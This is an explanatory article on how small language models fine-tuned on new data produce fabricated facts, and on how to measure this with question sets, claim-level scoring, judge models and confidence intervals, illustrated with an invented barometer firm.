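# Fabricated facts in language models fine-tuned on small new datasets

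## Fine-tuning on new material and what counts as a fabricated fact

Fine-tuning means further training an existing language model on a smaller body of data. Companies use it to adapt a general model to their own products, manuals or records, and researchers use it to study how models take in facts. When the data contain facts that were not in the model's earlier training, the fine-tuned model often gives fluent but wrong answers to questions about them, with names, dates and figures that appear nowhere in the data. This is usually called hallucination, but studies use the word for different failures, which causes much of the confusion in the research.

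### How training puts facts into a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, also called weights) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, it is

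L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a training text contains the words "founded in 1911" and the year is one token. If the model gives 1911 a probability of 2%, the year adds 3.9 to the loss. Once the probability rises to 90%, it adds only 0.1. The loss doesn't depend on whether the year is correct, so a text with the wrong year would train the model just as well.

Pre-training runs this procedure over trillions of tokens, many of them from the web, and produces a base model, which has only been trained to predict text. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers as an assistant. The loss is the same, though developers usually compute it only on the response tokens. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes this kind of training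 as central to making a base model follow instructions but a bad way to add knowledge, because the data are comparatively few and a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a new association reliably.

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA might train a 4,096 × 16 matrix B and a 16 × 4,096 matrix A. The model then computes with W plus a scaled copy of the product BA. A and B together have about 131,000 entries, or 0.8% of W's 16.8 million. Porwal, S and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, used a variant that also compresses the fixed weights, and trained 1.16% of the parameters of Llama-2-7B-chat, a seven-billion-parameter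 assistant model from Meta. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, updated all of their model's parameters and left open whether their results hold for LoRA.

"Small" here means models of roughly 0.1 to 8 billion parameters and sources of a few pages to a few thousand examples. The source is the set of documents or question-answer pairs used for fine-tuning, against which a judge can check the model's answers. Porwal and colleagues used 1,260 question-answer pairs. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) used 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, all later than the pre-training data of its Llama-2 model. Training on the plain articles lasted two epochs (complete passes through the data) of about 15 weight updates each, which is very little training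 for a few hundred facts.

### A one-page source

Ostrey Barometers is an invented firm with a one-page history. Edith Marrack founded the firm in Whitby in 1911. In 1934 it opened a second works in Hull, managed by Tobias Renn. A fire destroyed the Whitby workshop in 1952, and in 1968 Marrack's nephew sold the business to a competitor for £240,000. The page doesn't include a headcount or the competitor's name.

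Researchers build sources like this on purpose. *Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) uses 23 invented companies, each with an overview, a product catalogue and a quarterly financial report, and 690 questions about them. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) presents fictional events as web-style documents and as question-answer pairs. Because the material is invented, a right answer is very unlikely to have come from pre-training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.0% on the questions about the invented companies before any training on them. Gekhman and colleagues considered using made-up facts but decided against it because they were concerned that a model may handle fake facts differently from real ones.

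There are two basic ways to train on the Ostrey page. The first, continual pre-training, continues next-token prediction on the page as it stands, so the model sees each fact once per epoch, in one wording and one order. The second turns the page into question-answer pairs, such as "Who founded Ostrey Barometers?" with the answer "Edith Marrack", so the training task is much closer to what a user will later ask the model to do.

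In an experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered 4.2% of questions correctly after training on raw company documents, against 81.8% after training on instruction-response pairs drawn from the same documents. This difference can't all be credited to the format, because their method also extracted the facts one by one and paraphrased each several times, so the training data repeated each fact more often and in more wordings. Repetition alone doesn't close the gap either, since raw-text training on 100 rephrasings of each document reached only 17.7%. Training on raw text also damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation, which the researchers had to repair with 10,000 general instruction examples.

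### Guessed, misplaced and lost

After fine-tuning, someone asks the model who managed the Hull works. This is a closed-book question, meaning the model must answer without the page in its prompt. The right answer is Tobias Renn.

Suppose the model answers "James Whitfield", but no such person appears on the page. Training has taught the model that a manager's name belongs in this spot but not which name, so the model fills the gap with a plausible one. The name is a guessed detail, and so is "about 120" when someone asks how many people the firm employed in 1920. The page doesn't give the employment figure, so no amount of training on it could have helped. Someone reading the answers can't tell the two cases apart.

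Suppose instead that the model answers "Edith Marrack", or dates the opening of the Hull works to 1952. The name and the year are both on the page, but they belong to other facts. This is a misplaced detail, meaning that the model has learned the item but given it in answer to the wrong question. A checker can easily miss the error because a search of the page for "Marrack" will find the name.

A lost fact is one unrelated to the firm that the model knew before fine-tuning but gets wrong afterwards. For example, the model correctly named Evangelista Torricelli as the inventor of the mercury barometer before fine-tuning, but now names Robert Hooke. Testing only on the Ostrey page would miss this error. Detecting it requires a set of held-out known facts, which are facts the model could state before fine-tuning and that the training data leave out. Because a model can answer the same question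 differently on different attempts, researchers sample its answers repeatedly to determine what it knows. Gekhman and colleagues class a fact as unknown only if none of 170 sampled answers is right.

These kinds of error can overlap. If the fine-tuned model credits the mercury barometer to Edith Marrack, it has both lost an old fact and misplaced a new one. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case, in which a model learns that an invented city, Bergadena, is in Greece and then makes mistakes about real cities such as Milan. The distinction still matters, because a model that guesses may only need more training on the page, but that training can also make it forget facts it knew before. A single error rate, such as 20%, doesn't show which kind of error the model is making.

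### What is not a fabricated detail

All the wrong answers above contain a fabricated detail. A specific claim (a name, date, figure or event) counts as fabricated only if the model presents it as fact and it has no support in either the source or real-world facts.

The answer "Edith Marrack founded the firm in Whitby, on the Yorkshire coast" includes a detail that isn't on the page, which never mentions Yorkshire. The detail is true, and the model learned it in pre-training, so it may be unwelcome padding but it isn't fabrication. Additions of some kind are very common. Porwal and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each answer of their fine-tuned model with a reference answer. It marked 43.88% as correct, 18.36% as wrong and 37.75% as correct with extra details. The model's answers averaged 86 words, while the reference answers averaged 48. The extra details were supposed to be relevant but unnecessary,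 but GPT-4 had only the reference answer to judge them by, and nobody checked whether they were true. Some of that 37.75% is surely harmless, but the study can't show how much of it is invented.

A refusal, or abstention, is a separate case. If the model answers "I don't know who managed the Hull works", training has failed to teach it the fact, but the model has made no false claim. However, a response that opens with a refusal may still go on to make one. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that don't exist and read 64 of the responses in which the model declined to answer. Of these, 17.2% contained a false or invented claim about something else.

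Errors made with the source in the prompt are reading failures, and they show little about what fine-tuning stored. For example, a model that answers "Edith Marrack" with the Ostrey page above the question has misread that page. Abonizio and colleagues kept the two conditions apart, using the untrained model's closed-book score as the floor and its score with the right article in the prompt as the ceiling. When a question is about a given text, the answer must match that text, even where the text is false. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document, so "Paris" is an error even though it is true.

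### One word, several definitions

Some of the confusion over the term "hallucination" comes from its history. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything the input document did not support, even if true. As models began to answer questions without a document, people increasingly used the term for claims that are false about the world. *Stick to What You Know* uses it in that sense. Porwal and colleagues use an older definition, content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source.

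Bang and colleagues object to this drift in meaning. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the prompt, and treat factual accuracy separately. A model whose training data end in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host is out of date, but by their definition it hasn't hallucinated. Similarly, if the Ostrey page had a misprint in the founding year, a model that repeated it would not be hallucinating.

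The work on how fine-tuning damages older knowledge uses a much narrower definition. Kaplan and colleagues, following Gekhman and colleagues, mean an incorrect answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Apply the three main definitions to the Ostrey model, with the page standing in for the world where the invented firm is concerned, and the verdicts come apart:

| Answer after fine-tuning | The source does not support it | It is false | It is a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right |
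|---|---|---|---|
| James Whitfield managed the Hull works (guessed) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edith Marrack managed the Hull works (misplaced) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robert Hooke invented the mercury barometer (lost) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whitby is on the Yorkshire coast (true addition) | Yes | No | No |
| "I don't know who managed the Hull works" (refusal) | No | No | No |

Under the last definition, a model would score zero even if it invented everything it stated about Ostrey Barometers, as long as its older facts were intact.

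Liu and colleagues propose that every study declare what it takes as the truth, which part of it the model can see, and which authority takes precedence when two conflict. A hallucination is then any claim that is false under those rules. Their scheme also allows a claim to be unknown rather than true or false, which matters when the source is short. The page doesn't give a headcount, so the answer "about 120 employees" counts as a hallucination only if the study has declared the page a complete account of the firm; otherwise it is unknown. Declaring this is reasonable for an invented firm but usually not for a real one, whose headcount may be recorded elsewhere.

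### Why the published rates don't line up

Studies that agree on what counts as a wrong answer may still use different denominators for the hallucination rate. Suppose the Ostrey model gets 100 questions, answers 40 correctly and 30 wrongly, and refuses the other 30. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers over all questions, which gives 30%. It separately reports wrong answers over answered questions, which gives 43%. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals, which gives 50%. On their benchmark, GPT-5 at its high setting had a hallucination rate of 81% but gave wrong answers to only about 49% of all the questions, because the rate excludes the 39% it got right.

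The questions differ too. Jung and Gonen ask about more than 60,000 invented terms and names, and count any response other than an abstention as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, a somewhat larger model from Google. Llama's rate seems to be low partly because it abstains readily, even when asked about things that exist. Wording alone can change the rate substantially. Gemma 3 12B's rate was 33% when it was asked whether an invented term existed, and 87% when it was asked what the term meant. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, instead ask for a 200-word overview of something real that includes three particular facts, and mark a fact as incorrect even if the answer only omits it.

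*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that differences in results across such benchmarks partly reflect different definitions. The problem is worse for someone fine-tuning a model on the Ostrey page, because neither of these benchmarks checks answers against a fine-tuning source, so a published 7% or 73% can't serve as a baseline. The meaningful comparison is between the same model before and after training, using the same questions and definition.

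## Measuring fabrication against the training source

Before fine-tuning, the tester finds out which facts in the source are new to the model and writes four sets of questions. The tester puts these questions to the model before and after fine-tuning and checks the claims in its answers against the source.

### What the model knows before training

The facts in real documents may not be new to the model. A company's manual, for example, may have been on the web for years before the model was pre-trained. If the model could already answer a question before fine-tuning, a right answer afterward is not evidence that fine-tuning taught it the fact, and a wrong answer means the model has lost the fact rather than guessed at something it never knew.

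Gekhman and colleagues sort facts with a method called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). A base model doesn't reliably answer a bare question, so each prompt starts with four solved question-answer pairs of the same type (a "4-shot" prompt). For example, a question about someone's occupation follows four questions about other people's occupations, with their answers. The choice of examples affects the answer, so the researchers repeat each question with ten random sets of four. For each prompt, they collect one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, in which it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The temperature setting, T, controls the randomness and is 0 for the greedy answers and 0.5 for the sampled ones.

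The measure behind the categories is

P_Correct(q, a; M, T) = the share of model M's answers to question q at temperature T that match the right answer a

The 10 greedy answers give the estimate for T = 0 and the 160 sampled answers give the estimate for T > 0.

| Category | Condition | Example from the study | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P_Correct(T = 0) = 1 | Founder of Science of Mind: every greedy answer is Ernest Holmes, which is right | 24% |
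| MaybeKnown | 0 < P_Correct(T = 0) < 1 | Capital of Toledo District: some greedy answers are Punta Gorda (right), others Belmopan | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | P_Correct(T = 0) = 0 and P_Correct(T > 0) > 0 | Scott McGrew's occupation: greedy answers include film director and actor, but a sampled answer is journalist (right) | 17% |
| Unknown | P_Correct(T ≥ 0) = 0 | Location of Benedict: answers include Louisiana and Texas, never Hubbard County | 36% |

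The shares are for PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on questions generated from the Wikidata database.

If the Unknown label works, a fine-tuned model should still fail on Unknown facts that its training data leave out. In five fine-tuned versions of the model, accuracy on such facts never rose above 3.2%. The label was less reliable with fewer than ten prompts, since a short test can miss facts that the model sometimes gets right. If a model has a 2% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt, it will fail all of ten attempts 82% of the time, but all of 160 attempts only 4% of the time.

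The same sensitivity can misclassify a fact when its answer is easy to guess. Suppose a model has no information about Ostrey Barometers and, when asked for the founding year, picks at random from the hundred years from 1850 to 1949. It will give the correct year, 1911, at least once in 160 samples about 80% of the time, and SliCK will then class the fact as WeaklyKnown. In the training questions of Gekhman and colleagues, only 5% of the "which country" facts were Unknown, against 53% of the birthplaces. Much of that gap surely reflects real knowledge, but countries are also easier to guess because there are only about 200 of them. For years and countries, a useful control is to ask the same question about a firm that doesn't exist and see how often the "right" answer still appears.

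Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to apply SliCK in full to a large dataset, but the method is manageable on a small one. A source with 300 facts needs 51,000 short answers.

Inventing the facts avoids most of this work. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) starts with a database of made-up people, properties and contracts, then fills templates with them to produce leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same sales agent can appear in all three, as in a real firm's files. Because the facts exist before the documents, the answer to every question is already known and nobody has to extract it by hand. Other researchers invent people and write biographies for them, as a later section describes.

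Testing with invented facts is less realistic. Gekhman and colleagues, who chose real facts, describe two main ways to invent one, each with a drawback. A fact whose subject and answer are both made up represents only a small part of real new knowledge, which mostly concerns people and places the model has already seen. A made-up answer about a real subject, such as a London birthplace for Barack Obama, overwrites an old fact instead of adding a new one. This suggests that results from a firm like Ostrey apply best to sources full of unfamiliar names, such as a company's internal records, and less well to news about famous people.

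Researchers who can train a model from scratch can also filter its pre-training data to control which facts are new to it. For *LittleLearner* (2026), Li, Zeller and colleagues filtered a pre-training corpus down to 88 billion tokens of material that matches the US elementary school curriculum. They trained models of 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on it, along with a model of each size on unfiltered text for comparison. Anything taught above fifth grade should be new to the filtered models, so researchers don't need to establish this by sampling. This makes the models useful for controlled experiments, but the method doesn't help researchers who work with a model already trained by a company such as Meta or Google.

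### Four sets of questions

Source questions test facts in roughly the wording of the training data, such as "Who managed the Hull works?" They show whether training stored the fact at all. These are the easiest questions to score well on, and their scores are the most likely to be overrated, because a model can learn to complete a familiar sentence without being able to use the fact elsewhere.

Reworded and combined questions test for that. "Which site did Tobias Renn run?" reverses the original fact, and "How many years after its founding did the firm open a second works?" requires two dates and a subtraction (1934 minus 1911, so 23). A wrong answer to the second question could be an arithmetic error, so Roig's hallucination figures exclude questions that require counting or adding across documents. A tester can address this more directly by also asking for each date separately.

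Unanswerable questions are about things the source doesn't contain. Some are about a missing detail of something real, such as the number of people Ostrey employed in 1920. Others are about something that doesn't exist, such as the manager of the firm's Leeds works. Roig takes names for the second kind from the unused part of the pool that supplied the documents, so they look as plausible as the real ones. Any specific answer is then a fabrication, and no judge has to decide whether it might be true.

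The unanswerable questions are worth including even when the model does well on the source questions, because Roig's results show that a model can answer accurately and still fabricate. With about 32,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, Qwen3-Next-80B answered 91.4% of single-document questions correctly but made up answers to 40.9% of the unanswerable ones. GLM-4.5 scored 93.6% on the single-document questions and made up nothing. Among the small models, Llama 3.1 8B got 64.5% right and made up answers to 62.5% of the unanswerable questions. These are reading tests, so the rates don't carry over to a fine-tuned model answering from memory, but there is no obvious reason why accuracy and avoiding fabrication should go together any better there.

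Questions about held-out known facts measure what the model has lost. The facts should come from the HighlyKnown category, because the model's answers to those were stable before fine-tuning. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned on HighlyKnown facts only, the model answered 98.7% of held-out HighlyKnown questions correctly but just 60.1% of the MaybeKnown ones. A wrong answer about a HighlyKnown fact is therefore a sign of damage, while the model may miss a MaybeKnown fact simply because its recall of that fact was already inconsistent.

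The held-out facts must also be separate from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues removed every training example whose subject or answer also appeared in the test set. For a stricter test, they held out whole types of question, then dropped five of these types because they were too similar to types in the training data. For example, they dropped places of death because the training data included places of birth. A tester with the Ostrey page could include some facts near the source (other instrument makers, other Yorkshire towns) and some far from it, since damage may not spread evenly.

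All four sets need the same prompts and the same sampling settings before and after training.

### Splitting answers into claims

Suppose someone asks the fine-tuned model about the Hull works, and it answers that Tobias Renn managed the works, which opened in 1952 and employed about 40 people making instruments that measure air pressure. Marking this answer right or wrong as a whole would throw away most of what it shows. It contains four claims:

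| Claim | Against the source | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Renn managed the Hull works | Supported | None needed |
| The works opened in 1952 | Contradicted (the page gives 1934) | 1952 is the year of the fire, so the detail is misplaced |
| It employed about 40 people | Absent | Nothing else supports it, so it is fabricated |
| Its instruments measured air pressure | Absent | True of barometers in general, so not fabricated |

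The further check takes extra time, but without it the table can't distinguish misplaced details from guessed ones, or harmless additions from inventions.

Claim scoring of this sort became common after Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied it to biographies written by language models. A person or a model breaks the answer into atomic facts, meaning short statements with one piece of information each, and then checks every one against a chosen source. If A is the list of atomic facts in answer y and C is the source, the score for that answer is

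f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A)

The model's score is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered. By this measure, Wikipedia supported 58.3% of what ChatGPT wrote in 2023 about people.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. A one-page company history meets the first and third assumptions fairly well. The second is more doubtful, since a wrong sale price counts the same as a wrong adjective. The score also excludes refusals and ignores omissions, so a model can raise it by writing less. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts per answer with the score.

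For fine-tuning, the bigger limitation is that "not supported" covers both contradicted and absent claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity AI, a search-based system. In 43% of them, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In another 23%, the problem was clear only from the whole page, often because expected information was missing. More recent schemes use finer labels. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, sorts claims into supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. These labels suit fine-tuning better, but none identifies a true detail in the wrong place.

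### How the scoring methods go wrong

Exact match, the simplest method, compares the whole answer with the reference, character for character or nearly so. A matching answer is always right, so the method's only errors are correct answers marked wrong. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that failed the match and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases, and 4 were more or less specific than the reference (such as a county instead of a town). Exact match is good enough for one-name answers but unsuitable for a chat model that replies with a paragraph.

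Matching names and numbers works on longer answers because a program searches the text for the expected item. Roig's version accepts different number formats, ignores the order of lists, and tells the model to mark its final answer so that the program can find it. The same output always gets the same score, which a model judge cannot guarantee. But the program checks only for the expected item, so an answer that contains "Tobias Renn" passes even if the rest of the sentence is invented. A looser check that accepts any name found on the page will miss misplaced details. Numbers need even more care, and a financial study discussed in a later section checks them at three levels.

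Claim scoring handles whole paragraphs, but it was slow and costly at first because people did the checking, charging about $4 for a biography with 26 to 41 facts. Min and colleagues therefore also built an automatic checker, and its best versions came within 2 percentage points of the human score. However, these are average scores, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out. ChatGPT was better at judging individual claims when used as the checker, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones, and it gave ChatGPT's own writing a score of 65.1%, compared with 58.3% from human checkers.

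Later versions of the method cost less to run and apply more widely, but they are still not dependable. *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version of the same two steps. *VeriScore* (2024) extracts only claims that someone could verify and checks each against ten web search results. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims so that they can share evidence, and reports a false support rate to show when a checker is too lenient. It also scores how well a tool splits an answer into claims. This matters because the split affects the verdicts, as *DecMetrics* (2025) notes from earlier work.

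*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful audit so far. It compared five ways of training Llama 3.1 8B to be more factual, and found that the choice of evidence, normalisation and judge changed the scores more than any of the training methods did. Two people also labelled 300 claims. VeriScore agreed with their joint verdict on 84% of them, while the two people agreed with each other on only 78% before settling their differences. On the claims where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of the claims it marked as unsupported did have support.

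Some of that must come from failed searches, since a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds nothing. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points with no change in the answers. A fine-tuner with a short source can avoid this problem by giving the checker the whole source, though others remain. Two runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims less than half the time. The way answers without claims are counted can also affect the score more than anything else. One model that had learned to reply in a word or so scored 10.1% when those answers counted as zero and 78.1% when they were left out.

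A model judge can also label an answer directly, with the source or a reference answer in its prompt. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared judges that split the answer into claims with judges that split the reference. Splitting the answer gave 96% to 98% accuracy on common misconceptions, which contradict the reference. But when an answer covered only half of the reference, GPT-4.1 correctly labelled it as partial 16% of the time by splitting the answer and 87% of the time by splitting the reference. Splitting the answer is therefore the right choice for measuring fabrication, as long as nobody reads the result as a measure of completeness. When Zhang relabelled 60 answers by hand, more leniently on omissions, the ranking of the designs reversed, so users have to decide what "supported" means before choosing a judge.

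More worryingly, judges sometimes ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judge models to grade by the reference supplied. On a set of science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about chance, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges typically erred by rejecting answers that matched the new reference. The effect almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own answer, so the cause is a conflict with the judge's prior knowledge, not confusion about the task. More detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning prompts didn't fix the problem.

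This fault should largely not affect questions about an invented firm, because the judge has no earlier information about who ran the Hull works. The risk is greatest with documents that report a change to a known fact, such as a notice that a well-known company has a new chief executive. The judge may then mark the fine-tuned model wrong for correctly giving the new fact.

Testers can still use model judges, since reading thousands of claims by hand isn't realistic. But they should read a sample themselves, perhaps 50 claims the judge accepted and 50 it rejected, and calculate the error rate for each group separately. A single agreement figure such as 84% hides the imbalance between these error rates that distorts the results.

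### A worked example

Suppose the Ostrey model gives 12 answers with five claims each, 60 claims in all. The page supports 33, contradicts 9 and doesn't mention 18. Outside knowledge shows that 6 of those 18 are true.

If every claim without support on the page counts as fabricated, the rate is (9 + 18) / 60 = 45%. Excluding the 6 true additions, as the previous section's definition of a fabricated detail does, gives (9 + 12) / 60 = 35%. A firm whose assistant must never go beyond its own documents might reasonably care more about the 45%, but it should call that figure the rate of unsupported claims.

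Sixty claims is a small sample. The usual 95% margin of error, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly at this size. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that even with 100 questions, such intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. With no errors at all the formula breaks down completely. A model that fabricates nothing in 20 answers would get an interval from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is

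(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

For p = 0.35 and n = 60, the numerator is 0.382 ± 0.125 and the denominator is 1.064, so the interval runs from about 24% to 48%. For the model with no errors in 20 answers, the interval runs from 0% to 16%, which reflects much more accurately what 20 answers can show.

Even a range of 24% to 48% is too narrow, because the formula treats the 60 claims as independent and they aren't. Once the model has put the works in the wrong town, its next few claims are likely to be wrong too. Min and colleagues found that facts late in an answer are much less accurate than early ones, and suggested that this is partly because errors carry forward.

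The correction depends on how strongly the correctness of claims in the same answer is correlated. If the correlation is 0.3 (chosen for illustration), grouping claims in fives inflates the variance by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2. The 60 claims then carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 20% to 54%. The effect can be much larger. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, accounting for repeated sampling of the same question can more than triple standard errors. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests models on strategic games, found intervals a median of 4.1 times wider when it accounted for trials that shared a prompt and a game.

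That last study used a cluster bootstrap, which is easy to apply here. A program draws 12 answers at random from the 12, with repeats allowed, keeps all the claims in each, computes the rate, and repeats this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of these rates is the interval. With only 12 answers, this interval is rough. Bowyer and colleagues found that standard corrections for clustering are also inadequate in small samples, and prefer a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own error rate. It is better to collect more answers, preferably many short ones rather than a few long ones. Estimating a rate of 35% to within 5 points takes about 350 independent claims, or about 770 with the correlation assumed above.

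The checker also makes errors. Suppose an automatic tool with VeriScore's error pattern had accepted the 33 claims and rejected the 27. About 18 of the 27 rejections would be correct and about one of the 33 acceptances would be wrong, so the true share of unsupported claims would be nearer 31% than 45%. Intervals of the kind above don't account for this error, because collecting more claims doesn't reduce it.

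### The Lamini study

Porwal and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that closely resemble what a company might do, and it shows how hard published rates can be to interpret. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat for four epochs on 1,260 question-answer pairs drawn from the documentation of Lamini, a software library for building language models. GPT-4 then graded the model's answers to test questions, producing the shares mentioned earlier (43.88% correct, 37.75% correct with extra details and 18.36% wrong).

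The paper describes a test set of 140 questions, but no whole number of answers out of 140 gives those percentages. They fit 43, 37 and 18 answers out of 98. The paper's other figures for the same test also fit a total of 98, such as the 81.6% of answers that ran longer than the reference. If the total was 98, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of wrong answers is 12% to 27%.

The test questions were also very similar to the training questions. The average similarity between a test question and its nearest training question was 0.89, where 1 means identical in meaning, so these were mostly source questions in the terms used above. For a harder test, the researchers had GPT-4 merge pairs of test questions into 38 combined ones. The error rate rose to 23.68% (9 wrong answers), but 38 questions are too few to show a real difference from 18%. One error was a clear fabrication. When asked whether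 Lamini could work with audio and video, the model answered that it could be trained on both, but according to the reference answer, Lamini isn't designed to process video directly.

The "extra details" figure is the most likely to be mistaken for a fabrication rate, because nobody checked whether the details were true. A detail missing from one reference answer might appear in another of the 1,260 pairs, in which case the source supports it. It might also be true general knowledge, like the remark in one example that fine-tuning can take a lot of computing power. If none of the 37 answers with extra details contained a fabricated one, at most 18% of all answers did. The share would be lower if some "wrong" answers were only incomplete, since GPT-4's instructions put partial matches in that category too. If all 37 contained a fabricated detail, the share could be as high as 56%.

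A separate test looked at whether the model had learned the library's vocabulary. The researchers picked out 39 new names of functions and parameters. They classed 23 as names that give away their purpose, such as "cancel_job", and 16 as names that don't, such as "test_cache". Then they ran four tests in sequence, and only the names that passed one test went on to the next:

| Test | Names that passed, out of 39 |
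|---|---|
| Describe what the function does | 23 |
| Name the function that does a given task | 9 |
| Pick the right name from a list with similar made-up ones | 1 |
| Recognise its similarity to a function in another company's software | 0 |

Self-explanatory names belonged to 20 of the 23 functions that passed the first test and all 9 that passed the second. The model therefore seems much more likely to have inferred a function's purpose from its name than to have recalled the documentation. The third test supports this reading more strongly than the paper notes. Each list contained the real name and four made-up ones, and the model got one of the nine right, whereas guessing would get about two.

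These results are better evidence about learning than about fabrication. The researchers recorded whether the model produced the right name, but not whether its failures were invented functions, real functions in the wrong place or refusals. They also didn't report the chat model's scores on the same tests before fine-tuning, so the reader can't tell how many of the 23 descriptions Llama 2 could have produced from the names alone. If it could have produced 20, the reader would have to interpret the whole table differently.

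The model's age also limits how widely these figures apply. Llama 2 came out in 2023, and anyone choosing a small model in late 2026 would pick one several generations newer. A newer model might learn more of the 1,260 pairs or refuse more readily, so neither the 18% nor the 1 in 39 predicts how it would perform. It is worth testing any model for a gap between answering familiar questions and knowing the functions, but a test set as similar to the training set as this one will not reveal that gap.

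## Why details the model failed to learn are guessed

The fine-tuned Ostrey model names James Whitfield as manager of the Hull works because training failed to store the correct name, Tobias Renn, and because the model gives a name anyway instead of declining to answer. These are separate problems, so fixing one may not fix the other.

### The form of an answer comes before its content

Suppose a source has 300 question-answer pairs, and 60 of them ask for a person, like "Who managed the Hull works?" In one epoch, the model trains on 60 answers that are a person's name, but only one of them is "Tobias Renn."

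A model can remove much of its loss by learning only the form of the text. Suppose a made-up graduate's major is one of 100 equally common subjects, each a single token in a vocabulary of 32,000. A model that gives every token equal probability has a loss of ln 32,000 ≈ 10.4 on the major. Once it has learned that a major goes there, but nothing about this graduate, its loss is ln 100 ≈ 4.6. Text about anyone's degree could produce this drop of more than half, but only text about this graduate can remove the remaining loss.

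A pre-trained model has already learned most of the form before fine-tuning starts. In the Benedict example from Gekhman and colleagues, the base model's wrong answers were all places. The model learns the content later, and the same study found that models fit unknown facts much more slowly than known ones.

During training, the right answer can become far more probable while the model still usually gives a wrong one. Suppose training raises the probability of "Tobias Renn" from 1 in 100,000 to 5%. The loss on the name falls sharply, from 11.5 to 3.0, but about 19 of 20 sampled answers will still be wrong. Most of them will be other people's names, because the model has learned that the answer should be a name.

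### An experiment with 64,000 invented people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed this order directly in *How do language models learn facts?* They trained a 44-million-parameter model from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a unique name and six random attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, major, employer and current city. A program wrote a new biography each time, shuffling the sentences and choosing from 25 wordings for each attribute. For each person, it reserved five wordings per attribute for testing, so the model couldn't succeed just by completing a sentence it had memorised.

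Because the attributes are random, a model that has learned nothing about individuals can reach a loss no lower than the average of ln(number of possible values), or about 6.8 for the lists in this study. The model reached this "no-knowledge baseline" very early in training and stayed there for a long time. It began to link people to their attributes only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. By the end of the standard run, the model had seen about 32 biographies of each person.

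The researchers traced the plateau to attention, the part of the model that lets it use earlier tokens when predicting the next one. To recall someone's major, the model has to use the person's name. Early in training it relied mostly on the surrounding words, such as "holds a degree in", which are enough to get the form of the answer right. When the researchers restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

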